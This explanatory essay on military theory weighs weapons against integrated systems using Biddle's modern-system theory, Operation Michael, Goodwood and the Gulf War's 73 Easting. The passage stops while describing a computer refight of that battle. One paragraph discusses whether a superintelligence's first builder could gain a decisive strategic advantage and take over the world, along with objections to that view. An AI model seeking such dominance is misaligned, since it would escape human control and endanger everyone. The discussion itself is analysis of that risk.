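# Decisive weapons and integrated military systems as explanations of victory

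## What it means to say that a weapon, or a system, won a war

Soldiers, historians and political scientists have generally explained victory in war in one of two ways. They credit either a new weapon, such as the machine gun, the tank or the atomic bomb, or the system of factories, supply lines, training schools, headquarters and tactics that puts the weapon into competent hands when it is useful. Governments act on these explanations when they choose between spending on equipment and spending on training, or decide how much to fear a neighbour's new missile. Their judgements have often been poor, partly because people who say that a weapon "won the war" can mean several different things.

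The Gulf War of 1991 is a well-documented example. In the months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, many people tried to predict how many casualties the United States would suffer in driving the Iraqi army out. *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), from the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat through historical data, reviews their forecasts. Press reports in September attributed an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. The Army's Personnel Command planned for about 40,000 losses. In December, military medical staff reportedly told the defence secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead. Academics and think-tank analysts gave lower estimates. Barry Posen expected 4,000 to 10,000 casualties, using the Allied losses in Normandy and the Israeli losses of 1967 and 1973 as a rough guide.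 Joshua Epstein ran a mathematical model of combat and got 3,000 to 16,000. John Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without a model and predicted victory within a week, with fewer than 1,000 American dead.

The ground war lasted a little over four days. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the official count as 148 Americans killed in action and 467 wounded. It reviews the forecast by the military historian Trevor Dupuy's firm, which was also too high, even at the bottom of its range. *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, puts the error of the best published forecast at a factor of three, the next best at a factor of six, and most at more than ten, while some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. The official figures listed above were too high by a factor of roughly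 thirty to sixty-five, so they were not the worst.

Some of this error arose because the early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps plus Marines. Worry about casualties then helped to push the Bush administration towards a larger flanking attack, so the battle those estimates assumed never took place. But as late as mid-February, long after the plan had changed, Personnel Command was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. The actual losses were also unusually low by historical standards. The American-led Coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle calculates that this death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a famously one-sided victory.

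Posen, Epstein and Mearsheimer all correctly predicted that the Coalition would win. They expected the ground fighting to last no more than about three weeks, and their casualty estimates were wrong to varying degrees.

### Numbers, technology and force employment

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle sorted existing theories of victory into three families, which the historian Shawn Woodford summarises in the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). The most familiar is preponderance, which means having more soldiers, weapons or economic output than the enemy. This family includes the staff officer's rule of thumb that an attacker needs three men for each defender, and most of what international relations scholars mean when they call a state powerful.

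Technological explanations take two forms, which are easily confused. In the systemic form, an invention changes the balance between attack and defence for everyone who has it. For example, the machine gun favoured the defender, and the tank then shifted the advantage back to the attacker. The dyadic form compares two particular opponents by the quality of their tanks, aircraft or missiles. Much dyadic modelling is based on Lanchester's laws, equations from the First World War era that relate numbers and individual effectiveness to the outcome of a fight.

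The remaining family is force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses the people and weapons it has. Woodford also includes skill, experience, morale and leadership in this category. Historians and military staffs have always written about these things, but international relations theorists have mostly ignored them, and combat modelers tend to hold them constant or leave them out, on the grounds that nobody can measure them.

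Biddle complained that all of these views are plausible but none has much evidence behind it. Nobody had found good empirical support for the three-to-one rule or for Lanchester's laws, and predictions from force employment had a poor record too. Woodford adds, fairly, that the whole field of security studies has this problem. Mearsheimer, who looked hard at the quality of the armies, made the closest prediction in 1991, but one success is weak support for force employment. Like everyone else, he did not foresee the long air campaign that came before the ground attack.

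Biddle's own theory centers on what he calls the modern system, a set of linked methods, developed by 1918, that reduce an army's exposure to fire while letting it move and fight. Readers have disagreed about how strong a claim this is. According to *Military Power* (2005), a review that shares the book's title, Biddle argues that force employment matters as much as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. *Biddle* (2006), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, corrects a bolder summary in which superior tactics always win, noting that Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm an advantage in force employment.

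All three families start from an army already in the field with its weapons and ammunition. The term *integrated military system* also covers what it takes to create and sustain that army, and includes production, supply, maintenance, training, command and force employment. It is much broader than Biddle's modern system, which concerns what armies do once they are fighting. This breadth is also a weakness. The winner's weapons, factories and tactics are all part of "the system", so a historian can credit it with any victory without ruling out any other explanation. A useful explanation has to name a specific link, such as the supply of spare parts or the training of pilots, and show that the result depended on it. The same test applies to a claim that a single weapon won a war.

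### Battles, campaigns and surrenders

Such a test needs a definite result, and "victory" can mean at least three, because military writers distinguish between levels of war. The tactical level covers battles and smaller fights. The operational level covers campaigns, in which a commander arranges when and where to fight battles to achieve a larger aim, such as capturing a region. The strategic level covers the whole war and the government's purposes in fighting it. Under the U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), success at the operational and strategic levels depends on how far the objectives achieved in battles contribute to winning a major operation or campaign. An army that wins a series of battles has therefore not succeeded at either level if those battles contribute nothing to the larger effort.

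The operational level entered American Army doctrine only in 1982. In *Levels of Failure*, LeFever (2020) argues that the three-level model has since come to be used to relate tactics to national policy, and that it does this badly. This section uses the model only to distinguish between different results, and it works well enough for that.

Milan Vego, who teaches operational art at the US Naval War College, gives priority to the levels of war above tactics. Wars "are not won or lost at the tactical level", he writes in *On Operational Leadership* (2015). He and Biddle, whose evidence is largely about who survives under fire, are mostly explaining different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Biddle sought to explain the military result in 1991, in particular the Coalition's losses, and set aside the war's "disappointing political outcome".

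In practice, one of these results can occur without the others. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that American forces had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet the United States could not impose its preferred form of government on either country. A state can also win outright and be worse off. Britain was on the winning side of both world wars, but according to Biddle (2007) in *Strategy in War*, the exhaustion those victories brought ended its global economic hegemony. Surrender also differs from the destruction of an army, because it is a decision made by particular people in a government, for reasons that may include hunger at home, fear of a coup or the hope of better terms. Historians can therefore agree on what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and still argue about whether it made Japan surrender.

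### Taking the weapon away

A cause is *decisive* for an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Testing whether a weapon was decisive means imagining the war without it, keeping everything else as close to the facts as possible, and asking what changes. The other side might win, or the same side might win a year later or with three times as many deaths. A weapon can therefore be decisive for the date or death toll of a victory without affecting who wins, so a claim that a weapon was decisive is incomplete unless it names the outcome.

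According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, Biddle regards the Coalition's victory in the Gulf War as over-determined, because its advanced technology would probably have won however the two sides had employed their forces. He also argues that without Iraqi mistakes, Coalition casualties would likely have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts. If he is right on both counts, Iraqi mistakes were decisive for the number of Coalition casualties but not for the Coalition's victory.

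One test of whether a weapon won a war is whether the side that had it would have lost without it. This comparison has to specify what would have taken the weapon's place, since an army that never had tanks would have spent the steel on guns or lorries and trained its men differently. The test also has trouble with victories that are over-determined. If superior aircraft and superior armour would each have been enough to win, removing only one would not have changed the outcome. Neither passes the test alone, although removing both would have lost the war, so such causes have to be tested together.

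Nobody can fight the war again, so Biddle used two substitutes. He compared parts of the same war that differed in the relevant respect, such as units with old tanks and units with new ones, and he used a computer simulation of one battle to change a single feature at a time. He acknowledges that the simulation is only as good as its assumptions about how weapons and crews behave.

### Necessary, sufficient, and sufficient only just then

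A *necessary* cause is one without which the outcome does not happen, and a *sufficient* cause brings the outcome about whatever else is true. Hardly anything in war is sufficient in this strict sense, since even the best weapon achieves nothing without fuel or against an enemy who has already withdrawn. People who call a cause sufficient usually mean that it was enough given the conditions that already held.

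In Weisiger's account, the German plan that defeated France in 1940 was a tremendous gamble that relied on deceiving the Allies about the main direction of attack. The popular version credits tanks and dive-bombers, but if French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner and sent towards the Ardennes the forces they were pouring into the Low Countries, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. The armoured thrust was enough to break the Allied front with the Allied armies where they were. The victory does not show whether it would have been enough with those armies thirty miles to the south, or against an opponent with a large reserve.

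People call a new capability a *wonder weapon* when they expect it to decide a conflict largely by itself. This comes close to claiming that the weapon is strictly sufficient for victory. The evidence for such claims is nearly always weaker, showing only that the weapon appeared and one side then won. The other conditions for victory are easy to overlook because they were in place before the weapon arrived.

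### When two causes multiply each other

Causes can also change each other's effects. In a hypothetical attack by 100 armoured vehicles, the attackers may or may not have new sights that let them see through dust, and the defenders may or may not mistakenly leave their own tanks in the open.

| Attackers' losses, out of 100 vehicles | Defenders dug in | Defenders in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Old sights | 40 | 32 |
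| New sights | 35 | 3 |

Against defenders who have dug in, the new sights save 5 vehicles, because there is little to see. With the old sights, the defenders' mistake saves 8. If the two effects added up, the attackers would save 13 vehicles and lose 27. If each cut losses by its own percentage, an eighth and a fifth, they would lose 28. With both, they lose 3. Most of the saving comes from the combination, because the sights help much more when there are targets in the open. In an *interaction* like this, two causes together do more than the sum of what each does alone.

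Credit for a victory cannot sensibly be divided into percentages when its causes interact in this way. With both causes present, removing the new sights raises losses by 29 vehicles, and removing the mistake raises them by 32. Those figures add up to 61, but the sights and the mistake together saved only 37 vehicles. A general who tested the sights against a careful opponent would find them disappointing, while one who saw them only in the lopsided battle would think them revolutionary.

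Biddle thought that most writing on the Gulf War went wrong by listing several causes but describing the effect of each separately, which gives the reader no reason to expect more than their sum. Addition alone could explain losses ten times lower than in ordinary one-sided victories only if there were many causes or some very powerful ones, and he could find neither. He proposed instead that the Coalition's technology interacted with the gap in skill between the two armies.

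### The argument about superintelligence

The same distinctions matter for a current argument about artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports some writers' view that whoever builds one first could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. Whether a technology gives such a lead depends on the circumstances. On the definition in the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now, and domination may be much harder than destruction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder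 be able to keep its position indefinitely, and leaves open whether anyone could. A machine that invents faster than everyone else might need little else to win if single inventions win wars, but it would need much more if integrated systems do. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, includes the objection that a wonder weapon may take energy, physical experiments and time to build, and may then fit badly into existing forces. Weisiger expects enemy countermeasures and the rate of resupply to hold back even a very capable military AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. These objections don't settle the matter, because a superintelligence might also be much better than people at running the factories, supply lines and armies.

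## How the modern system lets soldiers survive and advance under fire

By 1914 the armies of Europe had machine guns, magazine rifles and quick-firing artillery, with which a few defenders could kill most of a crowd of men crossing open ground. Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, describe how the officers Jean Colin and Wilhelm Balck concluded before the war that a frontal assault on such weapons could no longer succeed. An attacker had to find a flank or a gap, and a defender with enough men could deny him both by holding a continuous front. Military writers calculated how many men per metre that would take. By the end of 1914 the armies in France had enough, and for more than three years neither side could make a lasting break in the other's line.

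Biddle's modern system is the method for surviving and advancing under fire that armies had worked out by 1918. Weapons have become much deadlier since then, but he thinks this has mainly increased the range at which they can kill exposed soldiers.

### The tactical elements

Cover is anything that stops a bullet or a shell fragment, such as an earth bank, a ditch or a stone wall. Concealment, such as a hedge or a smokescreen, hides soldiers without stopping fire. Using either slows attackers and disrupts their formation. Ditches seldom run straight towards the enemy, and few have room for a company in line, so troops who follow covered routes split into small groups and arrive at different times.

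Dispersion, or spreading troops out, suits this kind of movement because a shell hits fewer men when they are scattered, and a group of ten can hide in a fold in the ground too small for a hundred. But it also makes troops harder to control, since an officer's shouted orders do not carry to men spread across several hundred metres under shellfire. Sergeants and lieutenants therefore have to choose their own routes and decide when to move, which Biddle calls small-unit independent manoeuvre. This takes long training and trust in junior leaders, and many armies lack one or the other.

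Advancing soldiers eventually have to cross open ground. Suppression makes this possible by keeping the enemy under cover and unable to shoot, whether or not the fire kills anyone. It uses a great deal of ammunition and works only while the firing continues. The bombardments of 1915 to 1917 often lasted for days, so the defenders knew where the attack would come, and when the guns stopped, the survivors climbed out of their dugouts and manned their machine guns. Attackers have to be close by when the fire lifts, but artillery cannot safely fire that near its own infantry. Small groups therefore carry light machine guns, mortars and grenades, and take turns firing while the others move.

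No single kind of unit can do all this. A tank can drive through machine-gun fire, but its crew sees little, and a soldier hidden in a hedge with an anti-tank weapon can destroy it. Infantry can clear the hedge, and artillery can suppress the anti-tank guns behind it. Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and aircraft together so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. This also takes time. Biddle and colleagues judged that attacking infantry is extremely vulnerable in a fast assault and valuable in a slow one, when it can dismount and advance behind an artillery preparation. Artillery also helps more when it has time to fire, while tanks do about equally well at either pace. A commander who attacks fast therefore loses most of the benefit of his infantry and artillery and ends up attacking with tanks alone.

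### One attack, made in two ways

Suppose 150 men have to take a trench 400 metres away, which the enemy holds with two machine guns. The numbers here are invented, and casualties are assumed to rise in proportion to the time men are visible and to the rate of enemy fire.

In the old style, the company walks forward in line at 80 metres a minute. Every man is in view for five minutes, which makes 750 man-minutes of exposure to the full fire of both guns. A machine gun firing several hundred rounds a minute can destroy the company in that time.

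In the new style, the officers have found a ditch that covers 250 of the 400 metres. The men cross the other 150 in short dashes at 180 metres a minute, so each man is visible for 50 seconds in all, and the company's total exposure falls to 125 man-minutes. While some groups dash, the others fire at the trench along with mortars and light machine guns, which cuts the defenders' fire to a quarter. The company's exposure is now equivalent to about 31 man-minutes of full fire, or one twenty-fourth of what it was. The ditch and the dashes reduce it by a factor of six, and suppression reduces it by a further factor of four.

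The elements also depend on each other, so an army cannot just adopt the easy ones. If the captain directs everyone by voice, the company has to bunch up and move together, and nobody stays behind to fire. If the mortars run out of bombs, the groups in the ditch can't leave it. Even when everything works, the attack takes perhaps an hour instead of the five minutes the old style took, which gives the defender more time to respond.

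### Depth, reserves and differential concentration

To break a front and not just take one trench, an attacker needs a large local advantage. He gets it by *differential concentration*, which means massing forces at one place and accepting weakness elsewhere. Suppose two armies of 100 units each face each other along 100 kilometres. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his units evenly. If the attacker puts 50 units on a ten-kilometre stretch, they face ten defending units and outnumber them five to one, although the armies are equal in size.

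The attacker now has only 50 units to hold the other 90 kilometres, and they need good defensive methods to survive there. He also cannot keep adding troops at the chosen spot, because terrain has what Biddle and colleagues call a "carrying capacity". Beyond that limit, extra units crowd the assault, make an easy target for artillery and lose the freedom to choose covered routes. They have to wait behind until the leading troops make room. A narrow attack also leaves long flanks, which the defender may try to cut through.

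The defender relies on depth, meaning a series of positions one behind another, so that the defence can hold even if the first position is lost. Positions several kilometres back escape much of the opening bombardment. Attackers who reach them have already lost men, cohesion and some of their artillery support. But with a fixed number of troops, a deeper defence leaves fewer at each position, and the front position will probably fall. Political leaders may also dislike a plan that gives up towns at the start.

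The defender makes up for the thin front with reserves, mobile units that he keeps out of the fighting until he knows where the main attack is. He cannot easily improvise them, because troops already in contact with the enemy find it hard to disengage and move. Every unit in reserve weakens the forward defence further, and reserves are useless if they arrive too late, so they depend on the delay that depth provides. By August 1941 the Soviet army had already stopped placing its anti-tank guns in a single line and begun to distribute them in depth, according to a Soviet work on anti-tank warfare that Biddle and colleagues review.

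When a concentrated attack hits a defence of this kind, it overruns the outposts and then the first main position, perhaps within hours. The defending commander now knows where the attack is and sends his reserves. While the reserves are on their way, the attackers run into a second position that their guns have barely touched, and have to stop, locate it, bring up artillery and start again. Some of the reserves dig in across the attackers' path. The rest strike at the sides of the corridor the attackers have opened. As the corridor lengthens, the attackers have to leave more units behind to guard it, until the leading force is too weak to continue.

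The same attackers might already have broken through a shallow defence. Behind the last position they would find headquarters, supply dumps and transport columns, which can hardly defend themselves. Even a modest force moving freely among them can make the whole front collapse.

### The race as a formal model

Biddle turned this race into equations, first in the 1991 study and later in the appendix to *Military Power*. The equations in the appendix calculate casualties, ground gained and duration from variables that include the number of troops on each side, the technology of their weapons, the width and speed of the assault, the speed of the defender's reserves, and the share of each force that is exposed. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (2015), which applies the equations to the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, explains some of the definitions. The measure of technology is the average date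 at which each side's main aircraft and armoured vehicles entered service, weighted by how many of each it used. An attacker breaks through if the ground he gains exceeds the depth of the defence. Assault velocity is distance divided by the whole time from the start of preparations, so a quick advance after three days of shelling counts as a slow assault.

Speed matters most to the race, and it cuts both ways. A fast attacker meets fewer reserves but loses more men, because he gives up scouting, covered routes and artillery preparation. In the 1991 version, casualties rise more and more steeply as speed increases. The number of reserves in the attacker's way when he reaches the back of the defence follows from simple arithmetic:

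reserves arrived = arrival rate × depth ÷ speed of advance

In this example, 1,000 armoured vehicles attack, ten defending vehicles arrive every hour, and the attackers must outnumber these arrivals by three to one to keep going. The loss figures behind the table are invented but follow the pattern Biddle and colleagues propose. They are the same at both depths, as if the defender had spread the same forward troops over twice the distance.

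| Speed of advance | Attackers surviving | Reserves met at 20 km | Ratio | Reserves met at 40 km | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km/h | 800 | 400 | 2.0 | 800 | 1.0 |
| 1 km/h | 720 | 200 | 3.6 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 2 km/h | 520 | 100 | 5.2 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 4 km/h | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.5 |

Against a defence 20 kilometres deep, the attacker succeeds at the middle speeds in the table. At half a kilometre an hour he is too late, and at four kilometres an hour he has almost no forces left. Doubling the depth stops him at every speed in the table. Doubling the rate at which reserves arrive would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies depth by that rate. Without reserves, the extra depth would only delay him.

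The real equations are much more complex, and Biddle and colleagues used them to challenge a widespread belief about NATO's defence of Germany. They found no minimum troop density below which the defence would collapse. Many analysts had put that minimum at about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres of front, whatever the size of the attacking force. In the model, when both sides shrank together, the attacker's gains grew gradually, provided the defender adapted by keeping a larger share of his troops in reserve and counterattacking more. At extremely low numbers the gains fell again, because the attacker had too few troops to hold the ground he took. They tested the theory on JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, since it compares one model with another.

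Biddle's equations failed to predict the outcome of the Georgian war. Russian forces broke through while advancing between 20 and 60 kilometres in a day, far faster than the equations allow for a successful breakthrough. To make the equations match the outcome, *Blitzkrieg reconsidered* had to assume that 95 per cent of the Georgian forward troops were exposed, whereas Biddle assumes 50 per cent for an army without the modern system. The paper suggests that psychological shock, which damages a unit's morale and cohesion, explains the difference.

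### What the theory predicts

Better weapons should make little difference between two armies that have both mastered the modern system, but they should widen the gap between an army that has mastered it and one that has not. This is because weapons mostly kill troops the enemy can see. If one army exposes half its troops and another exposes a twentieth, weapons that kill a fifth of the exposed troops will kill 10 per cent of the first army and 1 per cent of the second. If better weapons kill all the exposed troops, the second army still loses only 5 per cent, but the first loses 50 per cent and can no longer function as a fighting force.

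This picture understates the difficulty for the careful army. As sensors improve and weapons reach further, it has to hide better and further from the front to keep its exposure at a twentieth. It still follows the principles of 1918 but must apply them more skillfully. *Military Power* therefore treats the tank, the aircraft and the guided missile as important additions to a system that already existed.

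Extra soldiers help an army that can keep them alive long enough to use them, but a large army that moves in the open mainly offers more targets. Biddle therefore expects anyone who judges armies by counting weapons to overrate well-equipped but badly handled ones, such as Iraq's in 1991, and to underrate forces like the North Vietnamese of 1965 to 1972. He also expects economic strength to be a poor guide to military power, because many rich states never learn the modern system.

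### Operation Michael, March 1918

According to Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, Biddle's historical cases are battles that would seem to favour explanations based on numbers or technology. Biddle chose them because failure there would be strong evidence against those explanations.

On 21 March 1918 three German armies attacked the British on a front of about 80 kilometres near the Somme. They had some 6,600 guns and hardly any tanks. After a five-hour bombardment, short by the standards of the war, small groups of infantry moved between the British strongpoints and left them for later waves to deal with. By early April the Germans had advanced as much as 65 kilometres. The Allied offensive on the Somme in 1916 had gained roughly 10 kilometres in four and a half months.

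*Military Power* attributes the German breakthrough to German methods and to a British defence that was too shallow. The British had begun to copy German defence in depth, but they crowded too many men into the forward positions, and in places the rearmost line was little more than a marking on the ground. If technology favoured either attack or defence for everyone in a given period, the Germans should have failed, because machine guns and artillery still dominated the battlefield. The Germans had only a modest overall advantage in numbers and almost no tanks, which are usually credited with ending the stalemate.

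Numbers and fog also deserve some weight as explanations. The Germans heavily outnumbered the defenders where they attacked. Biddle can reply that massing at one point is part of the modern system, but the same fact also supports the view that numbers decide battles. The thick fog on the first morning is harder to classify. It blinded many British machine-gunners, giving the attackers concealment they had done nothing to create. It also cut the defenders off from one another, which hurt an army whose junior officers waited for orders.

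The offensive failed to split the British from the French or to take the rail centre of Amiens. The German infantry advanced on foot across ground that the fighting of 1916 had wrecked, and it outran its guns and supplies. Each side lost about a quarter of a million men.

### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

Goodwood offers the same test in reverse. By 1944 the British had tanks, radios and command of the air, which most accounts credit with bringing movement back to warfare, and they far outnumbered the Germans in front of them in nearly everything. Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues (2009), in *Breakthroughs*, count 4,500 Allied aircraft on the first day, 700 guns and 1,300 British and Canadian tanks. British tanks alone outnumbered German tanks and assault guns by 3.4 to one. The attack began on 18 July from a small bridgehead east of the river Orne, near Caen, and gained about ten kilometres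 in three days. The Allies lost around 5,000 men. Most counts of tanks knocked out fall between 300 and 500, though workshops later repaired many of them.

The ground was the best tank country in Normandy, but its stone villages stood 800 to 1,500 metres apart with open cornfields between them, so guns in one village could cover the approach to the next. A ridge gave the defenders a view over the whole battlefield. British intelligence expected only artillery beyond a railway line about eight kilometres from the start, but the Germans had arranged their defence in depth, hidden it well and kept much of their strength in reserve. The British tanks outran most of their infantry and came into the open in front of the ridge, where anti-tank guns and German armour were waiting.

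*Military Power* attributes the failure to a narrow, exposed and poorly coordinated attack against a deep defence. Posen and colleagues broadly agree that the British wasted their material advantage, but they think closer cooperation between tanks and infantry would have reduced the damage only somewhat, and that changing the result would have required a very different plan. Pushing so large a force through so small a space warned the Germans, whose reconnaissance saw the armour moving two days before, and let them gather enough troops to hold the threatened sector. It also jammed the British columns, which had to cross the Orne in stages. This argument, which again concerns the carrying capacity of terrain, supports force employment as an explanation but suggests that the operational half of the modern system mattered more than the tactical half.

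The British had almost every material advantage in the battle, but they made many mistakes and faced a competent enemy. Posen and colleagues regard the British failure as close to proof that material superiority is not enough in those conditions. They admit that the terrain alone might have doomed the attack, but doubt that better ground would have saved it. They would have preferred a battle in which a materially superior attacker does most things right against a competent defender. Operation Cobra, the American breakout in Normandy a week later, nearly fits, but the German commander made several serious mistakes.

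Historians also dispute whether Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, wanted a breakthrough. After the battle he said its purpose was to draw German armour away from the Americans. But the written orders of his subordinate Dempsey named Falaise, 35 kilometres from Caen, as an objective, so Dempsey plainly hoped for more. If Montgomery's version is right, Goodwood was less of a failure as part of the campaign, though the defenders still stopped a far larger tank force.

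### Where the theory applies

Biddle's theory covers only the control of territory in mid- to high-intensity continental warfare, meaning land campaigns between armies that fight with heavy weapons. It excludes guerrilla war, naval war, weapons of mass destruction, and the bombing of civilians. Within those limits, a capable attacker destroys enemy forces and takes ground quickly with few losses, and a capable defender prevents this. These aims often conflict. A government may bomb for months to spare its infantry, or invade at once and accept more deaths for a shorter war, so the same army can look strong by one measure and weak by another.

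The theory also depends on terrain continuing to hide people. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle conceded that a technology able to find and destroy targets wherever they hide would overturn the modern system, but he saw no such technology coming soon.

Another difficulty, which Owens raises, is that the side with the more skilful army has sometimes lost the war. Many historians think the German army fought better than its opponents in both world wars but lost because of Allied resources and bad German strategy. Biddle's theory is compatible with this because it explains single operations rather than whole wars. Operation Michael succeeded in that the attackers broke through a front that had held since 1914, but Germany lost many of its best assault troops and asked for an armistice in the autumn of 1918.

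## How skill and technology combined in the Gulf War

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle set out to explain why the Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the Gulf War. He found no earlier attack on this scale with so few deaths. The loss rate was more than twenty times as high for the Germans when they overran Poland and France, and about a thousand times as high for the US Marines who took the island of Tarawa in 1943.

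A death rate for a whole expedition is a crude measure because it counts clerks and lorry drivers as well as combat troops. The gap in vehicle losses is smaller but still large. In the Six-Day War, Arab armies had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, or one for every seven or eight of their own. In 1991, Biddle's lowest estimate is that at least 1,200 Iraqi tanks and other armoured vehicles fought back against the ground attack. The Coalition lost about 40 armoured vehicles, or one for every 30 of these. Per vehicle, the Iraqi armour that survived the bombing did at most a quarter as much damage as Arab armour had done in 1967.

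The war began with almost six weeks of bombing. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry in the front line, better-equipped army divisions behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its best troops, well to the rear. On 24 February the Marines attacked near the coast, while two American-led corps swept round the western end of the Iraqi line. The conscripts surrendered in large numbers. Two days later one of these corps, VII Corps, turned east and met several Guard and armoured divisions that Iraq had moved into its path to cover the retreat towards Basra. VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks in about 41 hours of fighting. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and 47 of its soldiers died.

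### Why no single cause is enough

The most popular explanation, that aircraft had destroyed the Iraqi army before the ground attack began, is only partly right. Aircraft destroyed about 48 per cent of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre, but the Republican Guard lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks, and about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived across the whole army. Even the 600 tanks that Biddle is confident fought back outnumbered the entire German tank force in Normandy in July 1944.

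The political scientist John Mueller thought the main reason for the result was that Iraqi troops had no wish to fight, so their tanks did little harm. In *The Perfect Enemy*, Mueller (1995) argues that Iraqi morale had largely collapsed before the first bomb fell. He estimates that Iraq may have had fewer than 200,000 troops in the theatre at the start of the war, where American commanders had counted 545,000. Of the 146 Americans he lists as killed in battle, Iraqi defenders directly killed at most 54. Most of the others died from friendly fire, unexploded munitions or a single missile strike on a barracks.

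Mueller's argument fits the conscripts at the border well, but not the Guard. American crews heard bullets striking their vehicles as they drove through the Guard's positions. Some Iraqi infantry stayed hidden until the Americans had passed and then fired rockets at them from behind. One Guard division counterattacked after dark, in several waves. Few of its men surrendered while they still had working equipment.

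The quality of American tanks also cannot explain the result on its own. The M1A1 had thermal sights, which detect heat through dust and darkness, as well as advanced armour and a gun that could destroy a tank 3,000 metres away. Most Marine tank crews had M60A1s, a 1960s design with none of these. Yet the Marines, who also met armoured divisions that fought back, lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their force. Biddle also points to the Army's National Training Center in California, where units with M1A1s usually lose mock battles against a resident force that plays an enemy with Soviet-type tanks. That force probably benefits from fighting on its home ground all year, but its record is still evidence against the idea that the M1A1 wins regardless of the opponent.

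Manoeuvre and superior numbers fail as explanations for similar reasons. The sweep to the west avoided most of the border defences, but it ended in frontal attacks on the Republican Guard from the direction the Guard expected. The Coalition outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre, but often not at the point of contact. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Guard brigade of about the same size, holding less than ten kilometres of front, and destroyed it without losing a man.

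The remaining explanation is that Iraqi soldiers were unskilled. Biddle agrees that they were, but doubts that they were worse than the Italians whom the British beat in North Africa in 1941, the Arab armies of 1967, or the Argentine conscripts who faced the Royal Marines in 1982. Yet the winners of those wars all suffered heavier losses than the Coalition did in 1991. This comparison is the weakest step in his argument, because nobody has measured the skill gap in any of these wars, which he admits is hard to do.

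### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle concluded that the Coalition's technology and Iraqi mistakes had made each other far more damaging. His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in open desert and named after a map grid line. On the afternoon of 26 February, the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of VII Corps in a storm of sand and rain. The naked eye could see a few hundred metres at best, while thermal sights reached 1,500 metres or more. According to *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992), three of the regiment's troops (company-sized units) had 28 M1A1 tanks and 37 Bradleys, lightly armoured vehicles that carry missiles and a small cannon. They ran into a Republican Guard brigade with 91 tanks and infantry carriers.

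Captain H. R. McMaster's troop attacked at once with nine tanks and twelve Bradleys, and hit 69 armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The troops on its flanks joined in, and together they destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and friendly fire probably destroyed a second Bradley.

The Iraqis had made their tanks much easier to find and destroy. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil, but the Republican Guard left its tanks on the surface and heaped loose sand around them in berms. On a flat plain, the berms showed where every tank was from thousands of metres away, and they gave no protection. American crews saw their rounds pass through a berm, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance. The Iraqis had also laid no organised minefields and dug no ditches to slow an attacker.

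The Iraqis had posted a few lookouts in front of the main position, but the Americans apparently destroyed these outposts before any sent a message, and the Iraqi commander did not take their silence as a warning. One captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off. In one sector, 18 minutes passed between the first contact with the main position and the first return fire the Americans observed. Iraqi artillery did almost nothing. It could not hit moving vehicles, and the Iraqi counterattack that night had hardly any supporting fire or smoke.

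American skill mattered too. The regiment kept a tight formation through a long approach in the storm, and 85 per cent of the 215 shots in its firing records hit their targets.

Biddle's account of how Iraqi mistakes combined with air power is the most original part of his argument. The storm kept aircraft away that afternoon, but weeks of earlier bombing still helped the Americans because it had taught Iraqi crews that sitting in a tank was dangerous. Many crews stayed in bunkers near their vehicles. When the first tanks exploded, some of the men still on watch mistook it for another air raid and ran for shelter too. The crews could have been back in their tanks before the Americans arrived if they had been warned, but they were not, and the Americans spent the first minutes of the battle shooting at empty vehicles.

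### Refighting the battle on a computer

If this explanation is right, the result would have been very different had the Iraqis dug in and posted better lookouts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, had the data to test this. Soon after the fighting, it had worked with the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to survey the battlefield and interview the participants. They then showed the participants an animated reconstruction and corrected the mistakes the participants noticed.

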